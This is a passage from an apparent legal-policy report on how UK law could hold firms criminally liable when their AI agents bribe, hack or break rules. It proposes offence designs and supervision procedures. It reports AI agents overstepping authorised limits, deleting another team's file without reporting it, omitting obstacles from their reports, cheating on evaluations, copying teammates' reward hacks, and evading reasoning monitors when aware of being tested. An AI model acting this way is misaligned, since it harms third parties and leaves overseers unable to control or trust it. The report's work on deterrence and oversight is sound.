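The model's developer is a more plausible "associated person" than the model itself, because a company is a legal person. Whether the developer performs services "for or on behalf of" the firm using the model depends on the arrangement. A developer that sells access to the same model to thousands of businesses is supplying something *to* the firm, much as an electricity company does. If the developer also hosts the agent, adjusts it for the firm's market and monitors its negotiations with customers, the developer begins to look like an outside sales agency, which would clearly be associated with the firm.

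Horder describes an associated person as someone the company ought to supervise. On that approach, a large AI developer usually would not qualify, because a firm with 400 staff could not realistically supervise it. A small contractor that sets up and runs the agent under the firm's instructions probably would qualify. The Law Commission notes that different businesses may prepare the data, train the model, adapt it, build the surrounding software and monitor the result, so a court might have to consider several suppliers separately.

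Even if the developer counted as an associated person, it must also have committed bribery, intending to win business for the firm. Because the developer is itself a company, the prosecutor would have to find a guilty senior manager or directing mind there, which raises the attribution problem again, one step further from the payment. Nobody at the developer knew the customer or the buyer. At most, its staff may have known that models like this one sometimes break rules to reach a goal. That is recklessness, which is not enough for bribery.

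The prosecutor would have a case if, for example, the contractor's engineer saw in the logs that the agent was paying customers' staff, realised why, and raised its payment limit so that the firm would keep winning business. The engineer would probably be guilty of bribery for the payments that followed, and would be performing services for the firm despite being employed by another company. The firm would then have to prove that its procedures for supervising the contractor were adequate. It would not have to prove this if the engineer had failed to understand the logs, even if the agent had made the same payments.

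## How an offence could be rewritten for AI agents

Parliament could close this gap by changing what the prosecutor has to prove. There are three main designs:

- A *human-comparison offence* would treat the AI agent as someone who works for the firm, and ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime.
- A *listed-result offence* would punish the firm for failing to prevent a particular result, such as a break-in to someone's computer, whether or not anyone had committed a crime.
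- A *supervision offence* would punish the firm for supervising its agent badly, even if nothing went wrong.

There appears to be no UK proposal from 2025 or 2026 for a failure-to-prevent offence aimed at AI. The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, proposes no reforms. Slaughter and May note that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 left the existing failure-to-prevent offences in place. The newest of them is still the fraud offence, according to *UK corporate criminal liability reaches its peak* by the law firm White & Case.

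The closest proposal to an offence written for AI agents is a set of amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that the House of Lords approved on 18 March 2026. They would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, such as material promoting terrorism or, for users under 18, material encouraging self-injury. Companies would have had to assess and address the risks before releasing a chatbot to the public, and offenders could have faced up to five years in prison, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act 2023, and section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a power to do so. The amendments were about what chatbots tell their users, so they would not have covered an agent that pays a bribe.

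### Horder's general offence and the Law Commission's caution

Horder wants failure to prevent crime to become the normal form of corporate crime, rather than a special rule for bribery, tax and fraud. Horder argues that in any company of more than one or two people, a crime involves both the person who committed it and the people who should have stopped it. The identification doctrine covers only the person who committed it, and works properly only in a company so small that they are the same people. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, liability depends directly on whether the board met its responsibility. The law already imposes such duties on some businesses. Those that handle waste, for example, have had to take reasonable measures since 1990 to prevent other people from disposing of it illegally.

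Horder's critique of the 2025 Bill, *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, extends the idea to all crimes, including those that require only negligence or no fault at all. The company would have a defence of adequate or reasonable procedures. If someone committed the crime by a "free, deliberate and informed act", the company would be liable only if that person meant to benefit it commercially. Horder thinks a company can also fairly answer for a crime that happens more or less by accident, if such an accident was always a realistic risk of the way it operates. He compares this to leaving a computer running continuously. If it eventually overheats, the owner bears some responsibility even if nobody can find the exact cause.

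This comparison suits AI agents well. A firm that leaves an agent running with access to its bank account may be unable to predict when or how the agent will misbehave, but it has chosen to take that risk. But Horder's offence would not cover this report's running example, because it still requires an associated person to commit a crime.

In 2022 the Law Commission rejected a general failure-to-prevent offence and preferred separate offences for particular kinds of crime. It thought that under a general offence firms would have to look for crimes that could happen in an enormous variety of ways, and that the cost of compliance could be huge. It also said that Parliament should create a failure-to-prevent offence only if there is a "demonstrable need" to make firms take precautions, and not just because the underlying crime is hard to prove.

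An offence for AI agents would pass the first of these tests. In the running case, there would be no crime to prove even if everyone at the firm confessed everything they knew, so the problem isn't a lack of evidence. Demonstrable need is harder to show for bribery, because there seem to be no public reports of an AI agent paying a real bribe. It is easier to show for computer hacking after the incidents of 2026. The Commission had already listed failure to prevent computer misuse as an option for reform, and thought it might be reasonable to expect employers to use technical restrictions to prevent such misuse by their staff.

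The Commission's concern about cost also applies somewhat less to software. A company with 20,000 employees cannot control what each of them says to customers, but it can usually prevent an AI agent from paying anyone who isn't on an approved list. How much such controls help depends on how many kinds of misconduct the offence covers.

### Comparing the agent with a human

The smallest change would be to add something like this to section 7 of the Bribery Act:

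> For the purposes of this section only, an AI agent that carries out tasks for C is a person associated with C. The agent bribes another person if a human who engaged in the same conduct, with the agent's apparent purpose and information, would commit an offence under section 1 or 6.

The firm would keep its defence of adequate procedures. The words "for the purposes of this section only" prevent a prosecutor from charging the agent itself.

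The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already uses a comparison of this kind. Under the Act, a self-driving vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence by an individual in control of it. The regulator can then act against the company responsible for the vehicle, for example by imposing a financial penalty. The regulator doesn't need to inquire into the software's purpose, because most driving offences, such as going through a red light, don't require proof of purpose. Bribery does require a purpose or knowledge, so the draft has to specify what the imaginary human wanted and knew.

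In the running example, the jury would have to imagine a salesperson who wrote that a payment to the customer's employee would secure the contract, made the payment and recorded it as a consultancy fee. That is very probably a bribe, so the firm would be guilty unless it proved its procedures were adequate. If the agent had made the payment because of a duplicated account number, the firm would be innocent.

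An agent's "apparent" purpose should mean the purpose a reasonable person would infer from its conduct and records. The court would need expert evidence where an agent's reasons are unlike a human's.

The draft includes "information" because one form of bribery depends on knowledge. Suppose the customer bans its buyers from taking money from suppliers. The imaginary human knows about the ban if the agent read it in the tender documents while preparing the bid, but not if it appears only in a file that the agent never opened.

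Fraud would be harder to rewrite. An agent might tell a customer that a product has a safety certificate when nothing in its files mentions one. A salesperson who did this would almost certainly be lying, but language models sometimes invent facts even when this doesn't help with their task. A jury that imagined a human in the agent's place would treat an ordinary software error as dishonesty. For fraud, the draft would need to require some sign that the falsehood served the agent's task, such as a pattern of errors that always favoured the sale.

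Drafters must also check what the comparison leaves out. The Law Commission considered a draft offence of failing to prevent human rights abuses, whose test was whether an act abroad would have been a crime in England and Wales. It covered encouraging or assisting an abuse but omitted the states of mind that English law requires for those crimes, so a company could have been guilty even if the person who helped neither intended nor foresaw the abuse.

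Another problem is that offering a bribe is itself bribery. If an agent emailed an offer but the firm's controls blocked the payment, the human comparison would still make the firm liable unless its defence succeeded. The Law Commission opposed extending failure-to-prevent offences to attempts, partly because this could punish companies whose controls had worked. Parliament could avoid much of the problem by covering only payments that an agent actually makes.

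The requirement of an intended benefit might also have to change. It protects companies from liability for people who commit crimes for private gain, but an agent that invents sales is trying to score well on a measure the firm chose. So there is a good case for dropping the requirement for AI agents, as long as the firm is not liable when it is the intended victim. The Law Commission wanted to protect companies from liability in that position, since they already have every reason to prevent crimes against themselves.

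### Punishing a listed result

The second design drops the underlying crime altogether:

> An organisation is guilty of an offence if an AI agent under its control causes a result listed in the Schedule, unless the organisation proves that it took reasonable steps to prevent that result.

The closest existing law is the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, under which the required result is a death. The organisation must have committed a "gross" breach of duty, meaning that its conduct "falls far below" what could reasonably be expected of it. Senior management's role must be a substantial element in the breach. According to the Act's explanatory notes, an organisation is not liable if someone died despite its reasonable safeguards.

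English law has already solved much of the problem for deaths. In *Corporate Manslaughter by Industrial Robots at Work*, Solaiman (2016) found that robots had killed at least 26 people in American workplaces over 30 years. Solaiman argued that the identification doctrine would in practice prevent Australia from prosecuting employers for such deaths, and that the country needed a dedicated manslaughter law. The UK already has one in the 2007 Act. If an AI agent running a warehouse sent a forklift into a worker, a prosecutor could use the Act without asking what the agent intended.

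The 2007 Act requires the prosecutor to prove a gross breach, while the draft above requires the firm to prove that it took reasonable steps. This could make a big difference. Although Solaiman counted 23 companies convicted of corporate manslaughter between February 2011 and November 2015, the same test has had a different record elsewhere. Parliament used it in a 2015 offence for care providers whose staff ill-treat or neglect people in their care, and by 2022 the Law Commission understood that nobody had brought a prosecution. The Commission suggested that the need to prove a gross breach might be one reason.

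Putting the burden on the firm is harder to justify here than in section 7. One of the Law Commission's reasons for accepting a reversed burden was that the prosecutor must first prove that somebody committed a crime. Here, the prosecutor would have proved only that a result occurred. That may be enough to justify reversing the burden if the result is a death, but the justification is weaker if the result is a payment.

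A death is a harm whatever caused it, but companies pay their customers' employees for many innocent reasons, such as refunding a train fare. The Schedule could list "a payment to a customer's employee that the customer has not approved". This would cover the consultancy fee in the running case, but also a payment to a duplicated account number, so the firm would have to defend itself in criminal proceedings over a clerical error. The more the drafters narrow the list, the more they have to specify why the agent made the payment, and the closer this design gets to the human comparison.

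Hacking is a better candidate, and the Schedule could list it as "access to another person's computer by defeating its security". With that entry in force, a prosecutor could have charged OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, had it happened in England, without finding a researcher who intended it. The words "by defeating its security" are necessary because AI agents visit thousands of websites, and an agent could otherwise commit the offence by visiting one that forbids automated visitors in its rarely read terms.

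### Punishing poor supervision

A supervision offence would not require any result:

> An organisation that uses an AI agent must supervise it so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, other people are not exposed to a risk of serious loss or injury from its conduct. Breaching this duty is an offence, whether or not loss or injury follows.

This wording follows section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which requires employers to run their businesses so that, "so far as is reasonably practicable", people other than their employees are not exposed to risks to their health or safety. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the prosecution alleged that the museum had exposed the public to the risk of legionnaires' disease from its cooling system. The Court of Appeal held that the risk was enough, so the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had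 inhaled the bacteria. An employer charged under the 1974 Act must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

Under this design, the firm in the running case might be guilty on the day it launched the agent, if it let the agent pay anyone and nobody checked the payments. The bribe would only be evidence of poor supervision. A firm would be guilty as soon as it removed its filter on payments to customers' staff, if keeping the filter was reasonably practicable and removing it created a serious enough risk. This avoids the odd result under section 7, where removing the filter is not an offence.

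Some international rules resemble such an offence, but they don't cover AI agents because, like section 7, they require a person to have committed the crime. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime requires countries to make a company liable if a "lack of supervision or control" by one of its leaders made a computer crime possible. As the Law Commission quotes the Convention, "a natural person" acting under the company's authority must have committed the crime for the company's benefit. EU directives on particular crimes, such as fraud against the EU's budget, use a similar formula and also require an offence by a person under the company's authority.

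Italy has gone further in principle. Its Law 132 of 2025 instructed the government to issue decrees within twelve months creating offences of failing to adopt or update safety measures for AI systems. The offences were to cover producing AI systems, putting them on the market and using them professionally. They were to apply only if the failure created a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security. Rules on company liability were to take account of how much control the company actually had over the system. Such offences fall between a supervision offence and a listed-result offence, because they require a real danger but nobody has to be hurt. They would not help with the running case, because a bribe for a supply contract does not normally create such a danger.

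Horder thinks offences of this kind suit areas with an expert regulator that can warn and advise companies before anything goes wrong. Health and safety has such a regulator, and so does online advertising fraud under the Online Safety Act. Prosecutors of bribery and fraud mostly react after a crime. The UK has no general regulator that inspects how firms supervise AI agents, so the authorities would usually discover poor supervision only after an agent had caused damage. In practice, a supervision offence would therefore work much like a listed-result offence with a very vague list.

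### Deployers and developers

In the running case, most of the duty should fall on the deployer, which chose the agent's goal, gave it access to money and could see its payments. The developer could do none of this. But the deployer cannot practically discover what the developer learned in testing, so the developer should have some duty too.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* is one of the few works to propose how to divide liability. It examines five scenarios with four parties each: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the humans whom the agent hires. In 9 of the 20 outcomes the party is not liable, but the agent accounts for five of those nine, and other parties may still be liable when one is not. The paper proposes strict liability for users where an agent's dangers are common knowledge, and for developers where their agents create risks to whole societies or economies. It compares such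 developers to chemical manufacturers whose products get into the water supply. It also acknowledges that years of research have not produced safeguards that users cannot get round. Strict liability would therefore punish even a developer that had taken every known precaution.

It would be better to divide the duty according to each firm's ability to supervise the agent. Horder and Watts, in *The scope of liability for failure to prevent economic crime*, argue that a company's link to the offender should depend on the nature and extent of its duty to supervise them. They focused mainly on parent companies and their subsidiaries, but the approach also fits a chain of AI suppliers. A developer that takes on more of the agent's daily running should carry more of the duty.

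The Automated Vehicles Act puts more of the responsibility on the supplier. The company that obtains authorisation for a self-driving vehicle is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. This makes sense for a product that does one job to a standard the state has approved in advance. But the deployer gives a general-purpose AI agent its job, and no authority has tested whether the agent can win supply contracts honestly.

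Another part of the same Act is a better model for developers. The consultation before the Act asked whether there should be new offences for corporate wrongs that result in death or serious injury. Mondaq's *Regulating autonomous vehicles consultation considers new corporate criminal offences* lists a general duty of safety and a failure-to-prevent offence among the options. Parliament instead made it an offence for the companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with a more serious version if someone dies or is seriously injured.

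A similar offence for AI developers would be fairly narrow. Suppose the developer in the running case had found in tests that its model paid bribes when the model was behind on its targets. If the developer warned the deployer and the deployer ignored the warning, the deployer should be liable for the bribe. If the developer hid the result, the deployer has a much better defence and the developer should be prosecuted instead. The 1974 Act also separates the duties of employers from those of manufacturers who supply work equipment. When one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI was when it tested its own agents, it should have both duties.

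A deployer should not escape liability just by showing that the agent surprised it. California's new law, AB 316, bars that excuse in civil cases, but defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. A similar rule would be useful alongside any of the three designs. The firm would have to explain what it did to control the agent, and could not simply say that the agent acted on its own.

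### Small firms

The size limit on the fraud offence would be a bad model for AI. Defending the limit, one government minister called the offence an "unnecessary burden" for more than 450,000 smaller businesses. Horder would exempt at most the very smallest companies, with up to 10 employees and a turnover of no more than £632,000, because most of them exist to support one person or family, not to grow.

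AI agents weaken this reason, because a firm with three employees can now try to grow very quickly. A firm's headcount is a poor guide to how much harm its agents could do. Parliament could base any exemption on the agents' powers, for example by excluding agents that cannot spend money, sign contracts or send messages without a human's approval.

It might be simpler to cover every firm and adjust what the law expects of each. The Law Commission wanted every new failure-to-prevent offence to include a defence that it was reasonable to have no procedures. A plumber whose AI agent only books appointments could rely on that defence. A two-person firm whose agent negotiates large contracts would need some procedures, though the court should not expect it to run the tests a bank would.

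### Whether a bad outcome is enough for blame

The most serious objection to rewriting an offence this way is that a firm should not be guilty of a crime just because its software did something bad. The Law Commission accepted that criminalising negligence in carrying out a positive duty is a "substantial step" that needs a compelling justification.

Under all three designs, a firm that took reasonable care is innocent, so the outcome alone is not enough to convict it. In practice, hindsight could make this test too strict. Once an agent has paid a bribe, it is easy to think of the control that would have stopped it and to conclude that any sensible firm would have had it. The Law Commission saw a similar problem with the word "adequate" in the Bribery Act, since it seems odd to call procedures adequate when they have just failed. It recommended "reasonable in all the circumstances" for new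 offences, and there is a strong case for using those words here. For AI agents, the circumstances should include what firms knew about such systems at the time.

Critics could still object that carelessness deserves a civil penalty, not a conviction. That is a fair point about a single mistaken payment, but it is less persuasive when a firm gives an agent money and a target, does not bother to check what it does, and profits from its bribes. Horder's book, *A theory of corporate crime*, argues that the law should put more effort into rehabilitating companies and rely less on punishment alone. That would suit AI cases, where a court may do the most good by making the firm fix its controls.

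### The closest fit

The designs give different results on small changes to the facts:

| Is the firm guilty? | Human-comparison offence | Listed-result offence | Supervision offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the buyer, apparently to win the contract | Yes, unless its procedures were adequate | Yes, unless it took reasonable steps | Only if its supervision was poor |
| The agent pays the buyer because of a duplicated account number | No | Yes, unless it took reasonable steps | Only if its supervision was poor |
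| The firm removes the payment filter, but the agent has not yet paid anyone | No | No | Yes, if keeping the filter was reasonably practicable and the risk was serious |
| The agent hacks a rival's computer to read its bid | Only if Parliament extends the offence to hacking | Yes, if hacking is listed, unless it took reasonable steps | Only if its supervision was poor |

The human-comparison offence keeps most of the logic of section 7. Something working for the firm must have done something recognisable as bribery, and the firm has a defence if it shows that it tried properly to prevent it. The offence also needs no new list of forbidden results, because it uses the crimes that already apply to people.

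The main drawback is that juries would have to decide what a human would have meant by conduct that no human chose. They could manage this for a disguised payment to a buyer, but it would be much harder for a false statement, because people and language models make false statements for different reasons. The offence would also not cover a firm that supervises its agents badly but whose agents, by luck, do nothing wrong, though the same is true of section 7 and human staff. For hacking, a listed-result offence would probably be better, because the result is easier to define than the purpose. A supervision offence makes most sense if Parliament first creates a regulator to enforce it.

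## What reasonable procedures would mean for AI agents

Under the human-comparison offence, the firm in the running case would be guilty of failing to prevent bribery unless it proved that its procedures were reasonable. No court appears to have decided what counts as reasonable procedures for software. For people, firms can consult the Ministry of Justice's 2011 guidance, *The Bribery Act 2010*, and the Home Office's 2024 guidance on the fraud offence in the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. Both set out the same six principles: assessing the risks, keeping procedures in proportion to them, commitment from the top of the firm, due diligence on the people who work for it, training staff and telling them the rules, and checking regularly that the procedures still work.

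Neither guide is binding. The Home Office warns that even strict compliance may not be enough if a firm did not address an unusual risk in its business. An AI agent with access to the bank account is an unusual risk for most firms.

There is little case law to help. The law firm CMS notes that recent bribery cases against companies have limited value as precedents because they ended in deferred prosecution agreements, under which the prosecutor suspends the charge while the company meets agreed conditions. It adds that even sophisticated controls have fallen short where a gap allowed bribery to happen. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment contractor with about 30 staff, is one of the few companies to have argued the defence before a jury. Its managing director had bribed someone at a customer, and the company argued that a small firm in a single open-plan office did not need elaborate rules.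 The jury convicted it in 2018.

### Knowing which agents exist and limiting what they can do

The Home Office says it will rarely be reasonable for a firm not to have even done a risk assessment. A firm assessing its staff can start from the payroll, but it may have no equivalent list of AI agents, especially if any employee can set up an agent with a company card. The first procedure is therefore to make an inventory of agents. For each agent, the firm should record the model and version, the task, the accounts and data it can use, how much it can spend, whom it can contact, and which human is responsible for it.

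The fraud guidance suggests assessing the risk of each role by considering opportunity, motive and rationalisation. Opportunity applies to software largely unchanged because it depends on access and oversight. An agent's nearest equivalent to a motive is its target. The Ministry of Justice warns about a "bonus culture that rewards excessive risk taking", and engineers who judge an agent only by contracts won create similar pressure. Rationalisation is harder to apply, but the vending-machine model came close to it when it reframed price-fixing as "market stabilization".

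Procedures should be proportionate to the risk. The Ministry of Justice says a firm needs no procedures for an associated person who presents no risk of bribery, but may need a lot for someone who negotiates with foreign officials on its behalf. Similarly, an agent that books meeting rooms needs very little supervision, while the agent in the running case needs much more because it negotiates with customers and can pay people.

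The choice of limit matters. A cap on spending would have made the "consultancy fee" smaller. A rule that the agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list, which only a human can change, would probably have stopped it. The firm could also require human approval for a few defined acts:

- the first payment to any new payee
- any payment or gift to someone who works for a customer
- any contract above a set value
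- any change to the agent's own permissions.

The list of actions that need approval should be short. If the agent needs approval for everything, the reviewer will get hundreds of requests a day and have little time for the important ones.

The firm could not make up for missing limits on the agent with good procedures elsewhere. According to the Ministry of Justice, a court is likely to focus on the procedures designed to prevent bribery by the particular associated person who committed it. An excellent anti-bribery course for the sales team would therefore do little for the firm's defence if the agent paid the bribe.

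The Home Office also tells firms to ask whether anyone has weakened or neglected an existing control. If a firm decides not to address a risk, it should record the decision and the name and position of whoever authorised it. In the version where the engineers removed the payment filter, someone would have had to put their name to the removal, which might have been enough to make the engineers keep the filter.

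### Testing in place of references

Due diligence normally means checking people before they start work for the firm. The Ministry of Justice says the appropriate level of checking may be low for a supplier of information technology services and much higher for an intermediary who will help the firm enter a foreign market. A firm that buys an AI sales agent through its IT department could easily check it only as an IT service, even though it does the work of an intermediary.

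An agent has no references or employment history, so the firm has to rely on the developer's test results and its own. The firm should ask what the model did wrong in the developer's testing and whether the developer will give notice before replacing the model. It should then test the agent on the kind of work the firm does, using mock bids that include some the agent cannot win honestly.

Testing is better at revealing a bad agent than at proving that one is safe. Suppose the firm runs 300 imitation bids and the agent never pays a bribe. An agent with a true bribery rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of paying no bribes in 300 runs (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05). So the firm can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 1%. At 20,000 tasks a month, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 200 bribes.

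The firm should repeat the tests whenever the model changes. According to the Home Office, firms typically review their risk assessments every year or two. That is far too slow for AI. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists four new models from OpenAI and Google between 12 and 18 November 2026.

Behaviour can change greatly from one model to the next. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

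A new model can also improve in one way and get worse in another. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A firm that tested only for improper actions would have concluded that the upgrade was safe, and its managers would then have relied on less complete reports.

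### The board, the staff and the agent's instructions

As part of top-level commitment, the Home Office expects senior managers to fund prevention and give the head of compliance direct access to the board. It also suggests a commitment to reject fraud even if the firm loses business in the short term. For AI agents, the test of that commitment will often be whether the board accepts controls that slow the agent down. A board that sees only quarterly totals cannot make that choice, because it doesn't know what the controls are or how much they slow the agent.

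The principle of communication and training needs more adaptation. An agent's instructions serve the same purpose as a staff policy. Telling an agent never to pay a customer's staff takes almost no effort, so a court would probably think badly of a firm that failed to do it. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omitted obstacles. But the coding agent at PocketOS broke explicit safety rules, so instructions should support technical limits, not replace them.

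The people who work with the agent still need training. Managers who set its targets should know that an impossible target raises the risk, and reviewers should know what a suspicious payment looks like. An engineer who notices one in the logs needs to be able to report it to someone other than the sales director whose figures depend on it. Both guides recommend whistleblowing procedures, which matter more at a firm that has replaced most of a sales team with software, because few people are left who could report wrongdoing.

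### Records, a way to stop the agent, and reporting

Monitoring an agent requires records that would let an investigator reconstruct its decisions. For the consultancy fee, the investigator would need the agent's instructions on that day, the model version, the documents it had read, its messages to the buyer, any reasoning it wrote before paying, and the name of anyone who approved the payment. The payment record would show only a fee to a consultant. English law sets no time limit for prosecuting bribery, so a firm that deletes its logs after 90 days may destroy evidence it would need for its defence.

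The firm also needs a way to stop the agent. Switching off the model may not be enough if the agent has already scheduled a payment for Friday or hired a freelancer who is still at work. A good procedure would cancel scheduled actions, block the agent's passwords, and name people who can do this at night and at weekends. The firm should practise the procedure. The Home Office recommends that people who did not write the fraud prevention plan test it, and the same would be sensible here.

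Finally, someone has to report incidents. Staff should record attempts that a control blocked as well as payments that went through, because ten blocked payments in a month are a warning sign of a problem with the agent's target or its model. Reports should also go to the developer, which may be able to correct a fault for all its customers. If a crime may have occurred, according to the fraud guidance, prosecutors consider a firm's cooperation and full disclosure when deciding whether and how to proceed.

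### How often agents misbehave

A firm needs some idea of how often controls will be needed to decide which ones are proportionate. No one has published rates of bribery by real AI agents. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether agents cheat on tasks.

Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios involving ordinary work and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that each variant was repeated five times. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

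In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating in its tests of models' abilities had attempted to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report it. A Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives the figures for five models on cybersecurity tasks, where cheating meant breaking the rules or going outside the task, for example by searching the internet for the answer. In one case, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and ran code that reached an internet service outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

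| Test | What it measured | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Cheating on ordinary tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%; Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| AISI | Attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tasks | Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%; Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%; GPT-5.5 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%; GPT-5.4 14.1% |
| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target on a difficult or impossible task | GPT-5.6 Sol 48%; GPT-6 Astra 0% |

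Neither 0.8% nor any other figure in the table is a reliable estimate of how often a firm's own agent will break the law. Cheating on a test task is not a crime, and most of what these tests counted would be at worst a disciplinary matter if an employee did it. An agent that games a scoring system may never pay a bribe. The rates also depend heavily on the setting. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in about one run in eight in AISI's tests, but overstepped in nearly half of OpenAI's, which OpenAI designed to elicit that behaviour.

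The differences in how often models cheat are still useful when choosing one. If a firm ran its sales agent on a model that cheated in most of Gray Swan's runs, when others cheated in about 1%, it would need a good explanation in court.

### What a random check would find

Suppose that the firm's agent carries out 20,000 tasks a month and does something seriously improper in 0.8% of them, or 160 tasks. The 0.8% is the rate for the best model on Gray Swan's test, used here only for illustration. If the firm reviews a random 5% of tasks, it will look at 1,000 and should expect to see 8 of the improper ones, though chance would usually put the number between about 3 and 13. The other 152 or so would go unreviewed.

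A check like this is good at showing that there is a problem but poor at catching any particular event, and it takes place after the money has gone. With 160 events, the chance of seeing none is well under 1%. If the agent paid just one bribe that month, there would be a 5% chance of it being in the sample. Even if the agent paid one every month for a year, the firm would more likely than not miss all twelve.

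At three minutes a task, reviewing the 5% sample takes 50 hours a month, while reviewing all 20,000 tasks would take 1,000 hours, or six or seven full-time reviewers. But some tasks are riskier than others. If only 300 of them involve paying someone new, a human could check every one before payment in 15 hours, and the consultancy fee would be among the payments checked. The firm should probably do both these checks and the random sample, because the sample may reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to check for.

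### Whether the reviewers would notice

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every improper act, and people checking automated work often don't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the scans. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from about 82% to 46%.

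Improper acts are harder to spot when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked participants to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the firm's reviewers missed 30% of improper acts, they would find five or six of the eight in the sample.

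Neither experiment involved payment records, so the exact numbers may not apply here. A payment labelled "consultancy fee" and accompanied by the agent's plausible explanation seems at least as easy to approve by mistake as a scan. It would help to show reviewers facts that don't come from the agent, such as who employs the payee. The firm could also add known bad examples to the queue and record how many the reviewers catch. If they catch two out of twenty, the approval procedure does little to stop bad payments.

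Software could do some of the reviewing. The Fraud Advisory Panel's *Failure to prevent fraud offence* notes that four of the six principles in the fraud guidance suggest using technology, including AI, for prevention. A second AI system can read all 20,000 tasks and pass the suspicious ones to a person. But *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting this kind of cheating. Efroni instead built tests with shortcuts in them, so that a program can automatically detect when an agent takes one. A firm can do this in tests, but in real work it doesn't know in advance what the misconduct will look like.

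### Where an agent is unlike an employee

Both guides assume that the people they cover can be deterred. Firms should explain the consequences of breaking the rules, and the Home Office suggests publicising the outcome of investigations, particularly the sanctions. An AI agent cannot go to prison, and there is no good reason to expect the threat of dismissal to work on it as it does on a human employee. The threat can still influence the people who set the agent's targets and permissions.

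Telling other agents about misconduct may even spread it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six models, in which agents shared a record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. News that a firm has dismissed a colleague for bribery is a warning to human staff, but a description of the same conduct may serve as an example to an agent. A firm should therefore remove rejected work from any record that its agents share, while keeping a copy for investigators.

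Agents are also likely to fail together. A team of 50 salespeople may have only one who is corrupt, but if 50 agents run on the same model with similar instructions, a situation that leads one to pay a bribe may lead them all to do so. Communication between agents adds to the risk. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. So the 160 events in the example might not be spread evenly over the year. There could be none for five months and then a thousand in a week, after a model update or a change in the market. A monthly sample would reveal the problem too late, so the firm would do better with an automatic limit on the agents' combined payments. It should also be wary of using the same model to check the agents' work, since the checker may miss the same problems.

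AI agents also differ in speed. Twenty thousand tasks a month is about 28 an hour, day and night, and a single task can do serious damage within seconds, as happened at PocketOS. No reviewer can intervene that quickly, so the most important controls are those that apply before the agent acts.

The most awkward difference concerns testing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Job applicants also behave well at interviews, but an employer has other evidence about them, and colleagues get to know them over time. A firm has little except tests to go on when it first decides about an agent, so it should start the agent with few permissions and add more only after checking its real work. It also should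 not rely on the agent's written reasoning as its only warning, because the report on AISI's tests found that neither asking the models whether they had cheated nor reading their reasoning caught every case.

Some differences make an agent *easier* to supervise. A salesperson who knows the bank password can ignore the rule about new payees, whereas a properly built payment system will refuse the agent's request. The firm can record everything the agent does, which would be intolerable for human staff, and can correct every copy overnight. This can help or hurt the firm in court. The Home Office says that what is reasonable depends on the firm's level of control and supervision over the person concerned. Firms have more control over their agents' permissions than over their employees' private conversations, so a judge could fairly expect more of them.

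### What other authorities look for

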